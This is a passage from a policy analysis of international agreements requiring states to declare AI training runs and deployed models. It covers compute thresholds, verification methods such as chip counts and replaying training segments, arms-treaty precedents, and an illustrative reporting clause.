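| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 17 months, the longest delay under the UN Register | 26 times | 4.4 times |

The slower rate deserves consideration because benchmarks may overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

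Those ratios alone do not affect the argument about delay. If real tasks are always 33 times shorter but lengthen at the same rate, a six-month delay still misses a threefold rise. Naam's other finding does affect the argument, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. The right-hand column could therefore be more accurate for practical work. Even then, a yearly report would miss almost a threefold rise.

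However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

Supporters of training declarations often point to how fast AI improves, but that is mainly a reason for short deadlines. A report due on the day staff first use a model misses no growth, although it gives no advance notice. Reporting five months earlier is justified only if the recipient can use the time, which it sometimes could. For example, a government that expected a rival's next model to be good at finding software flaws could spend those months repairing its own systems. It could do much less to prepare for a general improvement in reasoning.

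### How long models stay in internal use

The time between a model's first use and its release is rarely public. Exceptions include Claude Mythos Preview (six weeks) and GPT-4 (six months), the first two delays in the table above.

Two cases cannot show what is typical, and competition pushes companies, which usually want customers eventually, to release good models quickly. But a military laboratory does not seek customers, so it might never do anything with its models that outsiders would call a release.

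An AI model used only by its developer's engineers can still pose a threat. It can help build its successor, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this already makes a substantial difference. It can also cause trouble elsewhere before anyone has fielded it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An advocate of reporting at fielding could reasonably consider a prototype tank harmless, because it does no work while it sits on a test range, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to an unreleased model.

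Hidden use is thus a strong objection to requiring reports only at fielding. It is a much weaker argument for reporting training, since a duty to report first internal use would cover these cases too. But outsiders may find first use even harder to observe than a training run, which occupies many chips for weeks.

### Compute as a measure of what matters

Nearly all proposals for declaring training runs use training compute, measured in FLOP, to decide which runs must be reported. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. A treaty that adopted the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have missed most of that year's models from one of the leading developers. Other governments might not have noticed, because public estimates overstated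 the size of the runs.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability. They defend compute as a substitute because developers cannot confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and compute is relatively easy to define and count. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though better algorithms have driven much of the recent progress.

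Lowering the threshold is the simplest fix, but it would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Treaty parties would struggle to negotiate that often, so a technical body would probably have to make the changes.

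Another option is pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike FLOP, loss reflects better algorithms, but it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can only forecast it before a run starts, and two states would have to measure it on the same text to compare their figures.

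Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting all the compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities. They want to limit that total, but a state could also declare it every quarter. Companies would find it harder to evade a declaration of the total by splitting a large run into smaller ones. The definition deliberately errs on the side of counting too much, because Westover and Sheffield expect companies to relabel their work. However, other states could not tell from a quarterly total when a new model is ready.

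The proxy problem is serious, but most of it concerns the threshold and could be solved while keeping reports on training. A rule on deployed models would also need a threshold, to exclude minor systems such as spam filters. The advantage of such a rule is that finished models can be tested, so drafters could define what to report partly by measured ability. *The Closing Window* warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so this advantage is modest.

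### What a training report says about weapons

Suppose a state declares that it will train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP next spring. The model may later be used to answer customers, write malicious code, plan air strikes, or all three. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies, and predicts that frontier models will augment existing military tools. When the run starts, even the developer may not know which armed forces will use the model.

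The nuclear and chemical regimes suggest that declaring a large training run would be useful even before the model has a military purpose. Under those regimes, states declare an enrichment plant or a factory making certain industrial chemicals without waiting to see whether anyone will use it for weapons, because the owner could change its purpose later. Other states would learn of a similar potential from the declaration of a training run. They would learn little about intentions, however, and a government that sees every civilian model as a weapon could become more alarmed.

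Reports made when a system is fielded would be more informative for a weapon with one clear function, such as a drone that selects its own targets, than for a general model used in a headquarters. "Planning support" could describe almost anything such a model does, and a new instruction could change its use. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* excludes defensive AI tools from its reporting duty to avoid discouraging their use. This exclusion works poorly for a model that finds software flaws, because the same search can help people repair a system or attack it.

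A rule on training would also miss some weapons. The software that lets a cheap drone recognise a vehicle may need far less compute than any of the proposed thresholds, so other states would learn of it only if the state fielding the drone had to declare it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons could eventually produce such a duty. They are much less likely to cover general models with no weapon attached, and other states would reliably learn of those models only through a report at training or at first use.

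## How a declaration of a training run or a deployed model could be checked

A large training run leaves physical traces because it needs thousands of chips, electricity to run them and cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be to escape outside notice, measuring size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

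That limit is uncomfortably high. At the efficiency that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty assumes, 10,000 H100s would take about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less compute than that. A state could therefore train a model near the frontier in about four months at a site barely large enough for satellites to detect. If the state tried to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that even one with 100,000 chips would go unnoticed. A satellite image of a data centre also does not show whether it is training a model or running one for customers.

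Internal deployment leaves much less evidence. The chips are already running, so nothing outside the building has to change when staff start using a new model. A fielded military model may run on a ship or aircraft that no foreign inspector will board, and other states can observe only what the armed forces do with it. That behavior can be ambiguous, since faster planning at a headquarters, for example, could result from a new model or from better officers.

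### Checking one declared run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most complete method for checking AI declarations. Operators would confidentially declare the large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. A verifier, which could be another government or an international body, would then test whether the declarations were correct and complete. The method covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

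Suppose a state declares that one of its companies will train a model on 10,000 H100s for 120 days, using about 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors visit the address the state gives and count the chips. The company also writes a full plan of the run and deposits a hash of it, a short string that changes if anyone alters the plan but does not reveal its contents. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for scientific research, in which a researcher posts the specification of a training run beforehand and others check the run against it. They do not check how the researcher arrived at the specification, so this method would not cover the experiments that precede a final run.

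During training, the company saves snapshots of the model, as developers routinely do, and deposits a hash of each. The verifier later picks pairs of consecutive snapshots at random and repeats the training between them. If the result nearly matches the later snapshot in each pair, the company probably did the work it declared. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) developed an early version of this check and required it to use much less computation than the original run.

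If the run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50, the check takes about 5% of the original computation. A company that faked 50 segments would have a 93% chance of being caught. But a company could splice together the records of two different runs, which leaves only one false segment, at the join. The verifier would have a 5% chance of picking it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that need little computation on every segment. They would also require the company to start from random weights and use its data in random order, which makes it much harder to construct a false history that leads to a chosen model.

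The method is far from ready for a frontier model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a related technique on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Baker and colleagues also warn that a company could submit dishonest code, such as a "training" program that just loads finished weights hidden in the data.

Next, the verifier calculates the run's FLOP from the model's design and the amount of training data, and compares the result with the declaration. If the agreement also covers the model's abilities, the verifier can test the model directly.

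The verifier must then check that the cluster ran no other large workload. Over 120 days, 10,000 chips provide 28.8 million chip-hours. If the declared run accounts for only 90% of them, the rest would be enough for a second run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's reporting threshold.

Electricity meters can record when the chips were running, but not how much useful work they did. Suppose a training run used 50% of the chips' theoretical speed, but the company claims it used 35%. The run needed only 70% of the hours claimed, so the company could have used the other 30% for something else. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume the company worked efficiently. This makes cheating harder but could cast suspicion on an honest company with poor engineers, so they suggest offering such companies technical help.

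The verifier also has to look for clusters that nobody declared. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is still enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, and on these figures that is probably hiding a cluster rather than falsifying the records of a declared one.

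### Matching published models to declared runs

A verifier could also start with a finished model and work backwards. One of the tests that Baker and colleagues list requires any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. If a company published a model that matched none of its country's declared runs, the government would have to explain where the model came from, even if the verifier had not found the data centre where it was trained.

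A deployed model is easiest to match to a declared run when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can compute the file's hash and compare it with the hash deposited at the end of the run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that tie a run's data, code and dates to the exact file it produced. But even a trivial change to the file produces a different hash, so a developer that fine-tuned or compressed its model would need another record linking the new file to the old one. The rule would also have to allow for companies that build on a foreign model, since their own country would have no record of the original run.

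When customers use a model over the internet, outsiders never see its file. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, suggests that the cloud company hosting the model could check the file's hash. This does not work if the developer uses its own hardware. The verifier could instead give the public model and the verified one the same secret questions and compare the probabilities each assigns to the possible answers. That requires access to a verified copy, and a developer may refuse to let anyone else hold its weights.

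Matching fails for models that are never released to the public. Baker and colleagues point out that tests of public products would miss models used for disinformation, cyberattacks or unsafe research, which are among the uses a rival government would most want to know about. The check also happens only at release, which may be months after staff began using the model. Matching would discourage a company from hiding the training run of a model it hoped to sell, but a military laboratory could ignore the check.

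### What inspectors could do now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they examine need years of research. The table shows roughly when each method could be ready and how much it would reveal.

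| Method | When it could be ready | What the verifier learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | Now | Location and number of chips | What the chips compute |
| Electricity meters | Now for a whole site; later for single chips | When and how hard the site works | Model, data and code |
| Staff interviews | Now | Answers to agreed questions | Other subjects, if staff are careful |
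| Devices on network cables | Months for a first device; years for wide use | Hashes of the traffic | The traffic itself |
| Repeating parts of a run | After further research | Ideally, pass or fail | Model, data and code |
| Monitoring built into new chips | Several years | Signed records of the work | The contents, if the chip is secure |

With current methods, inspectors could confirm that a site had the declared 10,000 chips and that the chips had been used heavily for four months, but not which model the company had trained. These checks may be enough to start an agreement that only requires declarations, because a government could ask for an explanation if a site had been busy for months and nobody had declared a training run.

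Interviews could reveal more about the model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and a government would struggle to make that many people tell the same lie. But Baker and colleagues expect interviews to become less useful as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The more ambitious estimates depend on political will. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips within several months. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one such device, which technicians could then fit to existing chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that developing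 a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Building one device is much easier than fitting trustworthy copies to data centres in rival countries, but add-on devices still look far cheaper than new chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion.

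### Whether classified sites could accept the checks

Repeating a training run requires the company's weights, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two governments would build and guard together. The company's files would go in and only the result of the check would come out, so neither government would see the other's data. How to build a site that both governments would trust is still an open problem.

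Cankaya and colleagues describe a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and send the verifier only hashes. A passive optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator could check that nothing else was leaking. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

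Inspectors might see other sensitive equipment on their way to the server room, and encryption cannot prevent this. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI data centres away from such equipment. They also suggest researching data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to an undisclosed location. Disclosing the location of an ordinary military data centre may be less of a problem, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

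Armed forces could probably accept chip counts and an electricity meter at a separate military data centre. A foreign-approved device on the centre's network cables would be much harder to accept, because they would have to be sure it had no hidden functions. Checks on how a model is used would be harder still, because the operator must keep a record of questions and answers, which may include classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such records for only a few days or leaving them with the owner of the data, but an intelligence agency would probably still refuse.

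### Post-training, scattered runs and outside data centres

Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state would have to tamper with many monitored chips to get around rules on developing models, but that tampering with a few could be enough to get around rules on deployment or post-training.

Post-training is also harder to check by repeating it. In reinforcement learning, the model often generates its own training examples during training, so the verifier cannot require the developer to fix their random order in advance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that hardware records might in principle show whether a developer used reinforcement learning at all. Checking in practice which goals or principles the developer trained the model to follow remains an open problem.

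A state could also spread a run over several sites. Twenty sites with 1,000 chips each would have twice as many chips as the 10,000-chip example, and satellites might miss every site. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links and a slow external one, which would be fast enough to send answers to users but not to exchange the much larger updates that joint training requires. Inspectors could use such limits to check a site that a state had declared for running models only.

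Neither measure helps much if a company rents chips in a country outside the agreement. The company's own government could still have a duty to declare the run, but inspectors would have no right to enter the data centre. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work adds that many agreements may require monitoring every copy of a deployed model, which might be possible if developers kept the weights secure in a few data centres. That plan would fail if a copy were installed on a drone or a field computer.

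Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work. An AI model is easiest to check during training, when it still needs a large building full of chips, whereas a tank is easiest to check once a regiment has it, because an inspector can count it.

| | Training run | Internal deployment | Fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to outsiders | Site and power use, if large enough | Almost nothing | Behaviour, if anyone is watching |
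| Best check now | Chip counts, meters and interviews | Interviews | Intelligence |
| Best check with new technology | Repeating segments and accounting for chip-hours | Network devices and repeating sampled answers | Limited, especially for mobile weapons |
| Chips needed to evade the rule | Usually thousands | Possibly a few | Possibly one device |
| Could a classified site accept the checks? | Probably the simpler ones | Doubtful | Very unlikely |

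## Writing the reporting rule: when a modified system is new, and a worked example

A duty to report "new" weapons or models works only if the parties agree on which changes make an old system new. Armies upgrade tanks for decades, and a developer can keep training an AI model long after people start using it. A test that counts too few changes lets a state replace nearly everything in a declared system without reporting it again, while one that counts too many produces so many reports that other states stop reading them.

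### Numerical tests for a new missile

The strategic arms treaties used measurements to define when a modified missile was new. Under START I, a long-range missile was a new type if it differed from each type already declared in at least one of six ways. New START kept four of these tests and tightened two of them.

| Feature | Change that made a new type under START I | Change that made a new type under New START |
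|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
| Type of propellant in any stage | Any | Any |
| Length of the first stage, or of the missile without its front section | 10% or more | More than 3% |
| Diameter of the first stage | 5% or more | More than 3% |
| Launch weight | 10% or more | No test |
| Throw-weight (roughly, the payload) | Increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changed by 5% or more | No test |

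Under START I, a state with a missile 20 metres long (without its front section) and 2 metres wide at the first stage could lengthen it by almost 2 metres, or widen the first stage by almost 10 centimetres, before it became a new type. Under New START, the limits were 60 centimetres for length and 6 centimetres for width. START I also classed a missile as a "variant" if a dimension differed by more than 3% but not by enough to make it a new type. A one-metre extension would have made this missile a variant under START I and a new type under New START.

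The negotiators of New START chose 3% because it matched the tolerance for inspection measurements. Inspectors accepted a missile as the declared type if it was within 3% of its declared dimensions, so a stricter test would have led to arguments about measuring errors. The negotiators probably dropped the weight tests for a similar reason. An inspector can measure a missile's length in a storage depot, but its payload has to be worked out from flight data, and New START required the two sides to share much less of that data.

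These tests detect only changes to the missile's body. The length measurement leaves out the front section, which carries the warheads, so Russia could put the Avangard glider on an old missile without creating a new type. A better guidance system might let a missile destroy targets it used to miss, but it changes none of the six features. Under START I, even a large increase in payload did not make a new type if the first stage stayed about the same length and the missile did not count as new under the other tests.

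The tests handle gradual change well because they compare a missile with the types already declared, not with last year's version. If a state lengthens a missile by 2% five times, the total increase is 10.4%, which makes it a new type under either treaty. Under a rule that compared each version only with the one before, the missile would never count as new.

START I dealt with bombers differently, and its approach may suit AI better. A bomber counted as heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 kilometres or was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Because other states can measure an aircraft's area by satellite but cannot see its range, the treaty treated any bomber type with an area of more than 310 square metres as heavy unless the owner satisfied the other side that it met neither condition. The EU's AI Act uses training compute similarly, as a measurable stand-in that puts the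 burden of proof on the developer.

A change of role could also matter, even if the airframe stayed the same. A bomber refitted to carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles changed category on the day it first left the workshop. For most American bombers, this raised the number of warheads the treaty attributed to each aircraft from one to ten.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether a modified AI model counts as new depends on who modifies it. Anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run starts, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The Commission's reason is that developers compress models, merge their weights and train one model on another's outputs (distillation), which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

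A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version, with its own legal duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification indicates such a change. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that the threshold never applies to the original developer. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission will still judge each case on its facts.

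For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the training compute is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the efficiency that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty assumes, a company with 10,000 H100 chips would need 78 days of training to pass that amount.

The threshold falls if the company does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which the same chips would reach in about four days. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can make the rule 20 times stricter for everybody who modifies its model.

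The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number so that it would treat large and small models alike. For many language models, training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. If a company trains the same model on *D*′ further tokens, the extra compute divided by the original compute is simply *D*′/*D*. The one-third rule therefore asks, in effect, whether the company used more than a third as much data as the original developer. (This equivalence breaks down for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of the compute producing its own attempts.)

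Training a model with a trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company could train it on another 11 trillion tokens before reaching the Commission's threshold. If a defence contractor instead trained the model on a billion tokens of intelligence reports and attack plans, this would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one eleven-thousandth of the threshold, and could still make the model much more useful to a military headquarters. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet its criterion at present, and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

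The rule also has no provision for adding up the work of several companies. If three contractors modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they add 90% in total, but none of them crosses the threshold. Distillation creates another gap, because a developer need not count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. A small model for a drone could gain abilities from a parent trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still be well below 10²⁵ FLOP itself.

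The biggest problem with copying the EU's rule into an arms agreement is the exemption for the original developer. The state would take the developer's place, because it makes the declarations under such an agreement. A government that had declared a model once could then go on training it for years, and turn it from a translation tool into a planner of air strikes, without sending another report. The exemption is tolerable in the EU because the developer must keep assessing risks and updating its documents, and a regulator can ask for those documents, which a rival government normally can't do.

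### Testing what the model does

Compute is only a proxy, and the obvious alternative is to compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined this option in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and left the choice of threshold to policymakers.

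Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure the difference directly. One compares the two versions' scores across a range of abilities. The other compares their answers question by question, which can reveal changes that don't affect the scores. Suppose both versions answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly but fail on entirely different questions. On 400 of the 1,000, one version is right and the other is wrong.

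A rule based on direct testing would not count changes that don't affect behaviour, such as moving a model to new hardware. But testing takes more work than counting FLOP and can't be done until the modification is finished. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether a developer could instead set limits in advance on how far a model's behaviour would change with further training. They knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that one would appear soon. A drafter who wants a report before training therefore has to rely on compute, and can use behaviour only for later reports.

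Both tests would miss some important changes. If a headquarters connects an unchanged model to a system that assigns targets, neither the model's compute nor its answers to test questions change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that a new use can bring an AI system under stricter EU rules, for example when somebody moves a system designed for low-risk work into a high-risk area. It adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI is harder to determine. For an arms agreement, the relevant change might be a model's first use in targeting, much as START I reclassified a bomber once it could carry cruise missiles.

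### One model under eight rules

Suppose a defence ministry trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to help its staff plan operations. It allocates the computing power on 10 January of year 1 and starts training on 1 March. With about 20,000 H100s, the main run ends in late June, which leaves a month for post-training. Ministry staff begin using the model on 1 August. A headquarters receives it for operational use on 1 February of year 2. Neither year is a leap year.

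No rule in force would require the ministry to tell another state about any of this. The EU and American rules do not bind armed forces, and the Vienna Document has no category for an AI model. The table applies only the timetables of these and other rules, with the ministry reporting on the last permitted day.

| Borrowed rule | Report due | Days before first internal use | Days before fielding |
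|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, modified Code 3.1: decision to build | 10 January, year 1 | 203 | 387 |
| Proposed US quarterly rule | 15 January, year 1 | 198 | 382 |
| EU AI Act: two weeks after the developer knows | 24 January, year 1 | 189 | 373 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: five days before an unplanned activity | 24 February, year 1 | 158 | 342 |
| Start of training | 1 March, year 1 | 153 | 337 |
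| First internal use | 1 August, year 1 | 0 | 184 |
| Vienna Document: December exchange | 15 December, year 1 | −136 | 48 |
| Inter-American convention: 90 days after acquisition | 2 May, year 2 | −274 | −90 |

The first five rules give similar results, between 337 and 387 days before fielding. A drafter choosing among them should probably care more about which event other states can check than about the extra weeks. Other states may be able to see 20,000 chips at work, but not the ministry's allocation of computing power.

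The American date is partly a matter of luck. The proposal set quarterly deadlines, and the ministry happened to decide on the run five days before one of them. If it had decided six days later, on 16 January, the next deadline would have been 15 April, 292 days before fielding and 45 days after training began. Other states would then have had 90 fewer days of notice.

The EU date depends on when the ministry knew that the run would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. It knew this when it allocated the computing power on 10 January, so the two weeks start then. If it could claim that it had made no estimate until 28 February, the report would be due on 14 March, still 324 days before fielding because the deadline is only two weeks.

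Under the Vienna Document's timetable, other states would get 48 days' notice of fielding, by which time the ministry's staff would have been using the model for four and a half months. Even that much notice depends on where the dates fall in the year.

Now suppose that the ministry fields the model on 1 August of year 1, the day it is ready. The deployment plan for year 1 was due on the previous 15 December, 26 days before the ministry allocated any computing power, so the plan did not include the model. The ministry does not have to correct the plan, and the technical data are due only on the day of first deployment, so the lead time is zero. The lead time would still be 189 days under the EU timetable and 153 days if reporting were required at the start of training.

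This would hardly ever happen with a tank. A programme that takes 132 months passes through eleven Decembers between approval and fielding, and the army can list the tank in the last of them. But the ministry's model went from allocation to first use in 203 days. An annual exchange of plans gives warning of weapons because they take years to develop, and it can miss a system that takes less than a year.

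### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines an early notice with a later and fuller report. It is an illustration, and no state has proposed it.

> 1. A party shall notify the other parties at least 30 days before a training run expected to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP begins on its territory or on its behalf. The notice shall give the expected FLOP, the site and the starting date.
>
> 2. The party shall report on the resulting model within seven days after anyone first uses any version of it for work other than testing it, and in any case within 60 days after the main run ends. The report shall give the FLOP used, the date of any first use, the model's results on the agreed tests, and any military or intelligence role.
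>
> 3. The party shall send a new report within seven days if, since its last report, further training has used more than a tenth of the FLOP declared in that report; a result on an agreed test has risen by more than five percentage points; or its forces have begun to use the model, or one derived from it, in a new role.
>
> 4. A party that cancels a run or postpones it by more than 30 days shall inform the others within 14 days.
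>
> 5. The parties shall keep all notices and reports confidential. A technical committee shall review the threshold and the tests every six months.

For the ministry's model, the notice would be due on 30 January of year 1, 183 days before staff first use the model and 367 days before fielding. The fuller report would be due by 8 August, 177 days before fielding. When the headquarters receives the model in February, the ministry would have to report again if it had not declared that role. If the ministry instead fielded the model on 1 August, the others would still have had 183 days' notice.

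| Choice | What speaks for it | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: 10²⁵ FLOP | A developer can estimate it before training | Powerful models appear without a notice, or notices pile up unread |
| Recipient: the other parties, in confidence | States will disclose more to a few governments than to the public | Leaks, or a year without a single question |
| Content: three facts first, test results later | The state knows each fact by the time it is due | Every report describes the model's role in the same vague words |
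| Deadline: 30 days before training and seven days after first use | The others can ask questions before the run starts | Late notices, or "testing" that lasts until day 60 |
| Updates: training, test results or role | Each test catches changes that the other two miss | A model visibly improves or takes on new work, and no report follows |

#### The threshold

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover more of the leading models than the American figure of 10²⁶, but it would also cover many ordinary commercial models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

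A foreign ministry could handle tens of notices a year, but hundreds might overwhelm it. Raising the threshold would reduce the number, but it could also exempt dangerous models, because each year better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. To judge whether the threshold is right, the committee would therefore have to check both the number of notices and how much compute went into the models that worried the parties most.

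The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. Amending the Act itself is slower but has also proved workable. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the member states' governments adopted amendments in May 2026, less than two years after the Act was published. A treaty amendment that every party had to ratify could easily take longer. The clause therefore gives the review to a committee, although it leaves open whether one state could block a change. A veto would reassure the large powers but might also prevent the threshold from ever changing.

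The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a run that a developer estimates at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might use as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. The parties could account for this error by applying the threshold to the top of the estimated range, which would cover any run with a central estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

The illustration covers every kind of model above the threshold, but the EU's duties apply only to general-purpose ones. The Commission's examples of models outside its rules include large ones that only forecast the weather or play chess. A model that only recognised vehicles in drone footage would presumably be outside them too, and an arms agreement should not exempt it. The drafters could instead borrow START I's treatment of large bombers and count every run above the threshold unless the state satisfied the other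 parties that the model had no military use. Weather models would be hard to classify, since armed forces also use forecasts.

#### Content and confidentiality

The early notice omits the date on which training will end, so that rivals do not learn how long they have to attack. This gives the state only limited protection, because a government that knows the run will use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and judges from the site's power supply that it holds about 20,000 H100s, can estimate that training will take around 117 days.

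The drafters could hide the date better by leaving out the FLOP as well, so that the notice said only that a run above the threshold was about to start. Inspectors would then have no figure to compare with the hours the chips ran. If the agreement allows inspections, the drafters should probably include the FLOP and accept that rivals can estimate the date. The parties to an agreement that relies on trust and satellites may agree only to a bare announcement.

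Keeping the notices confidential would stop outside experts from reading them, and those experts often catch things that officials miss. Officials might also neglect the AI notices, as many already neglect other countries' biological weapons reports. The parties could meet twice a year, with each required to answer questions about its notices, which would at least give someone in every government a reason to read them.

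#### Deadlines

A 30-day waiting period would not have delayed the ministry, which had 50 days between allocating the computing power and starting to train. The four-month wait in the 1936 naval treaty would have delayed the training run until 10 May, ten weeks later than planned. Developers would strongly resist such a delay, and a government that feared falling behind would support them.

A state might still find 30 days too long in a crisis. The naval treaty's emergency exception is a sensible precedent, since it waived the waiting period but still required the report. If the parties added such an exception, they should monitor how often each state used it, because a state that declared an emergency before every run would in practice give at most a few hours' notice.

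A ministry could also put off the seven-day deadline for the second report by letting its planners use the model for real work and calling it testing. The clause limits this delay by making the report due no later than 60 days after the main run ends, whatever the staff are doing. In the example that date falls in late August, so mislabelling the work could delay the report by about two or three weeks. The 60-day limit also covers a model that the developer never declares finished, as New START's limit of 20 flights did for prototypes.

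#### Updates

The threshold of a tenth for further training is a judgement, like the EU's threshold of a third. In the example, a tenth is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the ministry's 20,000 chips about 12 days, compared with 39 days for a third. The clause adds up all training since the last report, so a state could not avoid the duty to report by dividing the work among several contractors.

For the tests, the drafters can follow New START and set the threshold just above the measurement error. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the examiners draw a fresh set of 1,000 questions each time, chance alone can easily move the difference between two results by 3.5 percentage points in either direction. A threshold of two points would therefore produce many reports of changes that were only chance. A threshold of five points would avoid most of these reports, but would miss small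 improvements until they add up.

However, a fixed number of points works badly near the top of the scale. A rise from 96% to 99% cuts a model's errors by three-quarters but would not trigger a report. The committee would have to introduce harder tests before the leading models reached that level, which could mean new tests at nearly every six-monthly review at the present pace of progress.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a new role. "Military planning" is too broad, since the ministry could move its model from supply schedules to air strikes without reporting the change. A list of perhaps ten roles, such as logistics, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and the choice of targets, would be easier to apply. States would then argue about the boundaries between the roles, as they once argued about which vehicles were tanks.
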